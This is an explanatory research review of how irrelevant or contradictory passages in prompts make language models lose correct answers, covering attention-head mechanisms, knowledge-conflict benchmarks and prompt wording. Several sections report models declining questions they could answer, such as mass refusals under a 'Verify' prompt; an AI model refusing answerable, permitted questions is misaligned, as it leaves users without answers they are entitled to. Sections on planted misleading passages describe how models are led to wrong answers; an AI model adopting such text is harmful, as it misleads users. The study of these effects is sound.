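Irrelevant text can make a model lose a correct answer even when the model can still find the information it needs. With essays as filler and a total length of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the relevant text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank space usually made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. In one example, a model had to calculate x₃ from x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. After 25,000 spaces, it restated all three conditions,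 worked out that x₂ was 100, and then wrote that it could not determine x₃ because it did not have the value of x₂.

Du and colleagues then blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the information and the question differed from the short version. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B still lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 19.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral 7B lost 11.8 and 15.1. This is probably because models see such distances less often in training. Distance wasn't the only factor, since accuracy still fell by up to 20% when the blank space came first and the information stood directly before the question.

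Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o had a net loss of 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 points on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 had a net loss of 3.9 points on MMLU but a net gain of 6.2 points on GSM8K.

Shortening the prompt recovers much of the loss. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on a benchmark of long documents. The method works only if the model can pick out the right information.

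### What happens inside the model

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Irrelevant text can therefore make a model lose a correct answer by raising the score of a wrong answer or lowering the score of the right one, and researchers have found evidence of both.

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe the first effect, which they call contextual entrainment: any token that appears in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer. Placing the word "Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" makes "Asia" a more likely continuation. Unrelated words, such as "Promotion", also become more likely. The tokens they tested normally had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and including them in the prompt could multiply these by 10 to 100.

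The meaning of the text still matters. A false statement, such as "Japan is in Africa", raises the probability of the wrong answer it contains more than a true statement does. A related statement can even help the model answer correctly. Asked to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

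Niu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, which are components that draw information from earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. For questions about capital cities, 36 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads caused most of the effect. On average, a distracting sentence moved the wrong capital it mentioned from 1,757th to 38th place among the possible next tokens. Switching off those 36 heads kept the wrong capital at about 1,290th and lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks by no more than about 3%. For other kinds of fact, the effect depended on different sets of heads, each making up 3% to 11% of the total.

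In the capital-city test, however, the correct answer ranked first on average with or without the distracting sentence, even though entrainment made the wrong capital more likely. Entrainment is more likely to make a model lose a correct answer when that answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one. It also can't fully explain the effect of random letters, which don't contain any of the possible answers.

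Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied the second effect. Placing "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence does not mention another city. They followed the computation through several models with about 7 billion parameters:

1. The model adds related information to its internal representation of "Germany". It still does this when the irrelevant sentence is present, so the knowledge has not disappeared. It also adds related information to "Computers".
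2. Some heads copy content from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.
3. Heads that look for a suitable answer, such as a city, mostly ignore the sentence.
4. Other heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, shift some of their attention from the question to the sentence. They then pass on less of the information that supports "Berlin".

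The irrelevant sentence hardly argues against "Berlin" directly. Most of the lost support comes from the weaker contribution of the question's own words. To find the heads involved, Kukreja and colleagues gave each one a score:

intrusion score = average of [attention to the irrelevant text × fall in direct support for the correct answer]

If a head's support for the correct answer rises, its fall counts as zero. None of the 20 highest-scoring heads were among those previously identified with entrainment, so entrainment and the loss of correct answers seem to depend at least partly on different heads.

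They then tested whether changing these heads would restore accuracy. In the main test, they stopped about ten heads per model (roughly 1%) from attending to the supplied text at the position where the model predicts the next token. They chose the heads using simple factual questions and applied the same set to four other tasks, including the two arithmetic benchmarks by Shi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. For comparison, they also blocked 20 heads, including some that help the model use relevant text. In a third test, they replaced the model's internal state at the final position with its state from a run without the irrelevant text.

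| Task | Loss recovered by blocking about 10 heads (%) | By blocking 20 heads (%) | By replacing the final state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (Yang and colleagues) | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| Arithmetic (Shi and colleagues) | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |

Blocking the smaller set recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and kept most of the benefit of relevant text. Replacing the final state recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information needed for the right answer was still available. Replacing the state is useful only for diagnosis, because it requires a second run with the irrelevant text removed.

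It is hard to remove the harm from irrelevant text without also removing the help from relevant text. A broader change restored every attention head in the models' middle layers to the output it would have had without the supplied text. This recovered 41% to 90% of the correct answer's lost logit when the text was irrelevant, but removed 45% to 87% of the benefit when the text contained the answer.

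Blocking selected attention heads is not yet a general remedy. It requires access to the model's internals and a label marking which part of the prompt is supplied text, and it does not determine whether that text is relevant. The tests also covered only base models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the same heads may not explain why much larger models lose correct answers when the prompt includes random letters.

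## What happens when the passage contradicts what the model knows?

A model that answers a question correctly on its own will often switch to a believable wrong answer if a coherent passage supports it. This is less likely if the passage is garbled, the error is absurd or the model is confident in its original answer. When the original answer is wrong and the passage is right, the model usually switches to the correct answer. A test therefore needs both true and false passages to measure how many correct answers the model gains and how many it loses.

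### How a conflict test works

The evaluator takes a question the model already answers correctly, supplies a passage that supports a different answer, and records the model's response. For example, a model that correctly dates the last Moon walk may keep its answer after reading the doctored passage that gives December 1975, adopt the passage's answer, decline to answer, or give some other date.

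Many papers summarise the results as a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = kept / (kept + adopted)

The ratio leaves out refusals and answers that match neither source. A model that keeps its original answer on 10% of questions, switches to the passage's answer on another 10% and declines to answer the rest has a ratio of 50%, although it no longer gives 90% of its original answers.

### From swapped names to convincing prose

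Early tests suggested that models tended to stick with what they had learned in training when a passage contradicted it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages containing the correct answer and replaced every mention of it with another name, date or number. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan on 6 April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

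Longpre and colleagues used T5, which they had trained to answer questions from passages. The version trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer for up to 20% of the altered passages, depending on the question set. A version trained on NewsQA, a collection of questions about news stories, did so for up to 75%. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorisation ratio rose with model size, from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

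Much of this reliance on memorised answers came from training. T5 was trained with retrieved passages that often lacked the answer, so it learned to answer without them. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, the memorisation ratio on one set of test questions fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. They selected questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, rather than questions it had answered correctly closed-book. A model that had only copied "Germany" from the passage had no stored answer to return to, so the test probably understates how often models give a stored answer instead of the one in the passage.

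Swapping names also produces odd text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still named Washington as the capital after being given this sentence. They suspected that models were rejecting incoherent text, so they had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting the wrong answer. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace and a government website.

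Models usually adopted the answers in these passages. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its own answer and found that 34 involved ambiguous passages, common-sense facts or leading questions.

They also varied how many passages supported each side. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works.

| Passages for the model's answer / against it | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) |
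|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 / 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| 1 / 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 / 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |
| 2 / 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

When given one passage supporting its answer and two opposing it, GPT-4 still kept its answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although a person with good reason to trust their memory would also lean that way. The order of the passages also mattered. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B's memorization ratio (how often it kept its original answer rather than switching to the opposing one) was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

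These percentages mix corrected answers with new errors, because the test included questions that the models had answered wrongly closed-book. GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of PopQA, and for those questions the opposing passage gave the right answer. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Switching to Preminger corrects the answer, whereas accepting a passage that says the capital of France is Néma introduces an error.

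### The size of the error and the model's confidence

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the two cases and varied how wrong the passage was. They had GPT-4o write about 1,300 questions from drug references, news stories, Olympic records and Wikipedia articles, then altered the answer in each source text. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted years by up to a century. They changed names to three increasing degrees, for example from Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

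One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The source gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg closed-book. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the passage gave that figure, and to 45 mg when the passage was altered to give that instead. When the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it still answered 20 mg. A plausible figure could change its answer even if it was false.

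The table gives the results for both kinds of conflict.

| Model | Known, false passage: kept (%) | Adopted (%) | Neither (%) | Unknown, true passage: adopted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
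| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus corrected their own errors equally often when given true passages, but false passages made GPT-4o lose 67% of the answers it had known and Claude Opus 42%. A model can therefore be better at resisting false text without learning less from true text. All six models are now old, so the differences between them matter more than the absolute rates. Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of only 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These figures are half the adoption rates in the table, apparently because the denominator also includes cases in which the passage was right, with equal weight.

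To measure confidence, they took the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. They then fitted a straight line for each subject:

share of answers adopted from the passage = a − b × confidence

Here a is the rate at which a model with no confidence in its own answer would adopt the passage's answer. The slope b ranged from 0.1 to 0.45. A model that is 90% confident therefore adopts the passage's answer less often than one that is 10% confident, by 8 percentage points at the shallowest slope and 36 at the steepest.

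Confidence is an imperfect guide to being right. Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were correct. Even so, Wu and colleagues could use confidence to recover some lost answers. They ranked each response's probability against others of its kind, and used the closed-book answer whenever it ranked higher than the open-book one. For GPT-4o, this cut the adoption of false answers from 61% to about 21%. It also raised the share of wrong answers that the model kept despite a true passage from 4% to about 17%. (I.e., twice the published summary figures, which have the denominator described above.)

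Adding four related documents to the false passage also reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer, from 58% to 38%. But when the main passage was true, the extra documents lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.1% to 92.2% and Claude Opus's from 93.9% to 84.3%.

### When the model is wrong and the passage is right

Most developers supply documents to correct or extend what a model knows. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested this case without altering any text. They asked the questions in six datasets closed-book, kept those that the model answered wrongly, and removed any whose passage did not contradict the wrong answer. Then they supplied the original passage and sorted the responses into three groups:

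- **Correct update:** the model changes to the right answer.
- **Incorrect update:** the model changes its answer but is still wrong.
- **Retained answer:** the model repeats its wrong closed-book answer.

A correct update means the model gained a correct answer, and it could not lose one on any of these questions. The table shows Llama 2 7B's results on this test and on a second one, in which the prompt also contained the model's own wrong answer.

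| Dataset | Correct update (%) | Incorrect update (%) | Retained (%) | Correct update, wrong answer added (%) | Retained, wrong answer added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.6 | 19.0 | 1.4 | 70.1 | 12.5 |
| SQuAD | 90.3 | 9.3 | 0.4 | 77.3 | 12.0 |
| NewsQA | 72.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 | 66.2 | 7.6 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 17.3 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 11.0 |
| SearchQA | 61.5 | 36.3 | 2.2 | 60.5 | 6.6 |
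| HotpotQA | 79.6 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 72.8 | 7.3 |

The model almost never repeated its wrong answer when the passage contradicted it. Most of its failures were new errors, which suggests that it was misreading the passage more than relying on what it had learned in training. The low repetition rates don't refute Longpre and colleagues' results, because a model is probably less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

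In the few cases where the model retained its wrong answer, the passage mentioned that answer 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts. For example, one question asks who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage says that Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model's closed-book answer was "Beyoncé". Llama 2 7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to retain a wrong answer if the passage mentioned it. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

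They tested the explanation by changing the text. Removing the start of the wrong answer from the passage made the model retain that answer less often, but correct updates did not increase, so most of those cases became different errors. Adding the wrong answer after the passage, labelled "Unrelated text", had a larger effect. On SQuAD, it raised retention from 0.4% to 12.0% and cut correct updates by 13 points.

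Part of that effect may have little to do with memory. Niu and colleagues found that any word in a prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, so the model might also have sometimes repeated a different wrong name in the same place. Adding a wrong answer that the model had not given would show how much of the effect depends on memory.

### How recent models respond

Contradictory text can still make newer models miss nearly all the questions in a set that they could otherwise answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) introduces a benchmark called GRACE, in which the reference text is a list of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each question comes with four versions of the list: one with the true facts, one missing a fact needed for the answer, one that leads to a wrong answer, and one with both the true and the false facts.

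When the supplied facts led to a wrong answer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it knew, and Llama 3.1 8B 12.0%, even though the prompt allowed both models to use their own knowledge. Llama declined to answer about two thirds of its known questions and answered 19.9% incorrectly. Qwen answered much more often. Across all questions with false facts, Qwen's wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 64 per hundred questions, compared with 19 for Llama.

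The models could still produce correct answers. Pham and Tran had them write notes that confirmed, contradicted or added to the supplied facts, then answer using those notes. Accuracy on the same questions rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

The strongest models did far better on MIST, a benchmark that Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. It has 1,000 questions, 800 adapted from existing benchmarks and 200 written for it. Each question appears in four conditions, with the same wording and answer key: alone, with text that points to a wrong answer, with text that points to the right one, and with irrelevant text.

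Their main measure is the share of known questions that a model answers wrongly when given the misleading text. This share is l in the headroom formula, which gives the lost and gained points in the table.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | With misleading text (%) | Share of known answers lost (%) | Lost (points) | Gained (points) | With correct text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 98.5 |
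| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 84.7 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 84.5 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 0.3 | 98.6 |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 0.4 | 98.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.7 | 70.9 | 20.1 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.5 | 32.3 | 50.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 | 55.9 |

For the large models, almost all the change came from losing correct answers. The smallest Qwen model also gained many correct answers from text designed to mislead it, which suggests that much of its instability came from guessing. High closed-book accuracy did not guarantee resistance to misleading text. Seed 1.8 scored only 2.7 points below GPT-5.5 closed-book but lost nearly four times as large a share of its known answers. Irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average by no more than 0.1 points, so its losses came from what the misleading text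 said and not merely from the presence of extra text.

The gap between GRACE and MIST may partly reflect differences between the tests, so it does not show that frontier models have mostly solved the problem. Many MIST questions involve mathematics or reasoning, so a model can work out the answer and check the misleading text against it, whereas a GRACE question asks for a fact that the model must recall. The misleading text in MIST is also more varied, with users' opinions and forum replies as well as passages. Sun and colleagues found that models were especially vulnerable to authoritative-looking text such as answer keys, retrieved documents and lecture notes.

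### Search results that disagree

A real search may return both true and false passages. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 254 questions written to produce conflicting or unhelpful search results. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 22.4% closed-book and 11.0% when the prompt contained Google results. With the results, it therefore missed at least half of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

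The net change combines opposite effects on old and new facts. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions whose answers last changed before 2024, but rose from 0% to 5.4% on those whose answers changed in 2025.

Conflicting search results hurt DeepSeek-R1 about as much as results with no right answer. Its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 12.5% on questions where the search returned a mixture of right and misleading answers, and from 20.9% to 9.1% where the search returned no right answer. Some of the losses in both groups were refusals, which Pham and colleagues found more often in DeepSeek-R1 than in OpenAI's models.

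Extra reasoning did not reliably help here, though it prevented many of the losses caused by random letters. On the 111 hardest questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7% with low reasoning effort, 17.1% with medium and 14.4% with high. Pham and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of reasoning gives misleading evidence more chances to influence the answer.

These questions are much harder than ordinary search queries, because the researchers revised them until several models failed. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 49.2% correctly even when given the gold documents and no others. On a sample of 50 questions, five researchers averaged 50.4% when given five pages, one with the answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. GPT-5 scored 37.8% closed-book and 63.8% with ChatGPT's own search, but it wrote its own queries and may have come across the published dataset.

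### Should the model follow the passage or resist it?

Researchers disagree about which response to a false passage is correct. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to answer "Taiwan" because that was the answer in their passage, while Wu and colleagues would count the same response as an error.

Tests of faithfulness measure whether a model follows the supplied text, while tests of factual accuracy measure whether its answer is true. FaithEval (Ming and colleagues, 2024) tests faithfulness with 4,992 pairs of questions and passages. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a model should reply "unknown" if the passage lacks the answer, report a conflict if documents disagree, and follow the passage if it contradicts common knowledge. In the last case, models often fall back on common sense instead, according to *HalluLens* (2025). This is consistent with ClashEval, where models were more likely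 to reject large errors than small ones.

The same response can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the passage says that no one has walked on the Moon since December 1975.

| Response | Faithfulness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "December 1975" | Right | Wrong |
| "December 1972" | Wrong | Right |
| "The passage says December 1975, but it was December 1972." | Right, if the test only looks for the listed answer | Right, if the test only looks for the listed answer |
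| "I can't tell." | Wrong | Declined, so a lost answer |

The response that gives both dates is probably the most useful to readers, but it passes both tests only because the marking is lenient, and it would fail both under strict exact match.

Following the passage makes sense when the documents are more reliable than the model's memory. A company that supplies its current refund policy does not want an answer based on last year's. Tests with false passages can also show whether a model uses the text at all, as in Hagström and colleagues' work with small models. The case against following the passage is strongest when the text comes from the open web. Pham and Tran cite the search engine that in 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day, repeating a joke and a satirical article.

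Whether a model should follow the passage or its memory depends on how often the passage is right when the two disagree. Suppose exactly one of them is correct in each disagreement. If the passage is right in 90% of these cases, a model that always follows it scores 90% and one that always answers from memory scores 10%. If the passage is right in only 20%, the scores are 20% and 80%. The instructions can describe how reliable the source is, and Wu and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions changed how often GPT-4 adopted the passage's answer.

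Pham and Tran put this in mathematical form. They award 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If π is the share of passages that are right, any fixed policy has the expected score

S(π) = π·S(true passages) + (1 − π)·S(false passages)

This is a straight line, but the best policy changes with π, so the highest attainable score follows a curve that no single line can match at every value of π. The size of the disagreement also doesn't indicate which source to trust, because it is the same whether the passage or the model is wrong.

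The AdaCAD method gives a passage more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. It raised Llama's score on GRACE from 55.7 to 66.8 points per hundred questions when the supplied facts were true. But when they were false, it raised the share of known questions that Llama answered wrongly from 19.9% to 69.7%, mostly because Llama gave wrong answers where it would otherwise have refused to answer.

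Pham and Tran's own system asks the user to estimate π. It then adjusts the odds that an answer taken from the passage is right:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of right passages in the system's training data, which was 25%. If the system gives such an answer a 50% chance of being right and the user sets π at 75%, the chance rises to 90%. The system answers only if its best candidate has a better than even chance, since a less likely answer would lose points on average. On GRACE, it scored 45.3 points with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. But on questions about housing law, where the model knew little, it scored 2.0, while Qwen scored 11.4 by simply reading the passage.

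Training a model only to resist misleading text can make it ignore good evidence. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer right answers over ones that followed the misleading text, using only prompts that contained such text. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 63.3% with misleading text but fell from 78.5% to 56.4% with correct text. When they divided the training equally among all four conditions, both accuracies rose above their original levels, to 63.1% with misleading text and 80.0% with correct text.

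## How do the instructions and the option to decline change the result?

The wording of a prompt can change how much a model relies on its memory or the supplied passage, even without more training, so an open-book score reflects both the model and the prompt. When Pandey tried alternative prompts on one small model, its score changed by only a few points, but in larger models the wording can determine whether a true passage appears to help or harm.

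### The same passages under two prompts

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) compared prompts on 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, a language model wrote three passages of similar length: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a plausible wrong answer, and one that left the question open. The older events, from January 2020 to April 2024, predate the stated training cutoffs of all five models tested on them. The newer events, from November 2024 to April 2026, fall after the stated cutoffs of all six models in the study. Each model also answered every question closed-book.

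The main comparison is between two prompts, both of which allow the model to decline:

- **Baseline** tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and warns that the passage may be incomplete, irrelevant or wrong. If the two conflict, the model should give the answer it believes is correct.
- **Verify** tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, relevant, consistent and trustworthy, then to answer with the passage as its primary basis. If the passage fails the check, the model must decline.

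Verify sounds like the safer prompt. On the older events, it did worse with both true and false passages. (The closed-book scores in the table are calculated from the number of questions each model knew.)

| Model | Closed-book (%) | True passage, Baseline (%) | True passage, Verify (%) | False answer adopted, Baseline (%) | False answer adopted, Verify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 77.4 | 55.9 | 79.9 | 86.8 |
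| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.5 | 82.9 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 59.8 | 84.2 | 65.8 | 82.1 | 91.6 |
| o4-mini | 62.4 | 85.8 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9 | 92.3 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 74.8 |

Compared with closed-book testing, true passages raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 14 points under Baseline and lowered it by 15 points under Verify. An evaluator who used only Verify would conclude that true passages reduce this model's accuracy.

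The check failed on false passages because it did not test whether they were true. A fluent false passage is relevant, consistent and apparently sufficient, so it passes, and the model then treats it as the primary source. For example, o4-mini was asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. It correctly named Xavier Becerra closed-book, and again under Baseline with a passage naming Julian Castro, but it answered Castro under Verify.

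With true passages, nearly all the correct answers lost under Verify were replaced by refusals. GPT-5.1 answered 550 questions correctly under Baseline but not under Verify, where it declined 536 of them. Sometimes a model failed on the same question with both the true and the false passage. Asked which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini answered correctly under Baseline with either passage. Under Verify, it declined when the passage was true and repeated the planted answer when it was false.

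Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. Under Verify, the five models scored only 56% to 66% with true passages but adopted 75% to 92% of the false answers. A model that relied on the passage alone should follow true and false passages about equally often, so the true passages probably supported their answers less clearly than the false ones. The automatic checks confirmed only that the right answer's words appeared somewhere in the true passage. Even so, the models could fill such gaps from memory under Baseline but not under Verify.

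### Why newer events behaved differently

The models correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about newer events closed-book, so Verify had few correct answers to displace. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers about newer events under Baseline and 91.2% under Verify. For older events, the Baseline figure was 42.7%.

Three models adopted fewer false answers about newer events under Verify, mainly because they declined more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption rate fell from 71.6% to 60.9%. Of the 247 questions on which it stopped giving the false answer, it declined 243 and answered four correctly. It also declined more often when given true passages, which cut its accuracy on those from 71.6% to 56.0%. Only o4-mini's adoption rate for newer events rose under Verify, from 80.5% to 94.2%.

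### Separating the check from the priority rule

Verify differs from Baseline mainly by adding a check and giving the passage priority. To separate the effects of these changes, Lai and Huang tested two more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. Passage-first tells the model to prefer the passage in a conflict but does not ask for a check. Soft tells it to weigh the two sources and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer and how many points that rate changed from one prompt to the next.

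| Model | Baseline (%) | Change from Baseline to Passage-first | Change from Passage-first to Verify | Verify (%) | Soft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3 | +15.1 | −1.8 | 95.6 | 69.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7 | +6.0 | −17.5 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6 | +3.4 | −4.2 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.1 | +2.3 | −2.4 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1 | +1.9 | −4.8 | 92.2 | 94.6 |

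Giving the passage priority without a check (Passage-first) increased adoption in all five models, and adding the check (Verify) reduced it in all five. The priority rule therefore seems to cause the harm, while the check offsets some or all of it. For Llama 4 Maverick, adoption was lower under Verify than under Baseline. For o4-mini, the priority rule added 15.1 points and the check removed only 1.8.

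Some of the reduction may come from extra refusals rather than better detection of false text, because Verify requires a model to decline when the passage is insufficient, whereas Passage-first allows it to fall back on its own knowledge. Lai and Huang also ran this comparison only on recent events, where most models already adopted over 90% of the false answers under Baseline. It is plausible that the priority rule caused the much larger jumps on older events, but this experiment did not test that directly.

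### What a warning restored

Another prompt, called Adversarial-Aware, warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge in a conflict. The next table covers only the older questions that each model knew, so every adopted false answer is a lost answer. (The Verify column adds the reported change to the Baseline figure.)

| Model | Known answers replaced by the false one, Baseline (%) | Verify (%) | Adversarial-Aware (%) |
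|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 82.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.1 | 89.0 | 53.5 |
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 82.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 12.9 |

With false passages, 552 of GPT-5.1's correct answers under Baseline changed to the planted answer under Verify. The warning restored 546 of them. For the other models, it restored 82% to 95% of such answers. The models could still give most of these answers correctly, and a few sentences of instruction determined whether they did.

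With the warning, every model's accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline on the older events. On the 902 recent questions, the warning lowered o4-mini's adoption of false answers to 75.2%, but it also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. These questions mostly concern events whose details will not change. For facts that do change, such as a company's refund policy, the same warning would make models more likely to give the outdated answer.

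### Is the model confused or obedient?

A model that answers a question correctly without supplied text but not with it may simply be following instructions. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known facts, with three retrieved passages for each. The instructions were to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". For comparison, Fasolino also tested the model closed-book and with three true but irrelevant passages. Each row of the table covers 147 runs.

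| Text supplied | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| Irrelevant passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The apparent collapse in the last row is the result of the model following the prompt exactly. It could have answered most of the questions from its own knowledge, but the prompt forbade this. When a prompt allows a model to use its own knowledge, the result can be very different. Under Lai and Huang's Baseline, GPT-5.1 declined only 5.3% of the questions about older events when the passage was insufficient.

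Instruction-following explains only part of the six-point drop with retrieved passages. In the closed-book test, the model correctly said that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search missed the relevant passage. Of the 33 failures with retrieved text, 18 were refusals and 15 were wrong answers. The drop itself is also uncertain because the 147 runs repeat just 37 distinct questions and the closed-book prompt necessarily had different instructions.

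Models also decline questions they know, even when the prompt permits them to answer. *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in at least seven of ten closed-book attempts. The prompt said that the text might not be helpful, and that the model could decline if the text was unhelpful and it did not know the answer. Llama 3 70B still declined 43.3% of its known questions when the text was uninformative. The instructions did not call for these refusals, though one of the two worked examples in the prompt showed a refusal, which may have encouraged more of them.

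Irrelevant text can cause both refusals and errors. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions it could usually answer closed-book. With ten irrelevant passages, the share it declined rose from 0% to 35.5%, and the share it answered wrongly from 21.7% to 50.0%. Refusals account for slightly more than half of the drop in correct answers, and errors for the rest. When one of the ten passages was relevant, the model declined no questions and got 1.3% wrong.

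Asking a declined question again can help show why the model declined. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a test that repeats the declined questions and instructs the model to always answer. In open-book tests, this method would show which of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly. Fasolino's model would presumably have recovered most of its answers.

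### When the passage falls short

An evaluator can't judge a refusal without knowing whether the passage was sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage as sufficient if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require an answer key, and a false passage can be sufficient.

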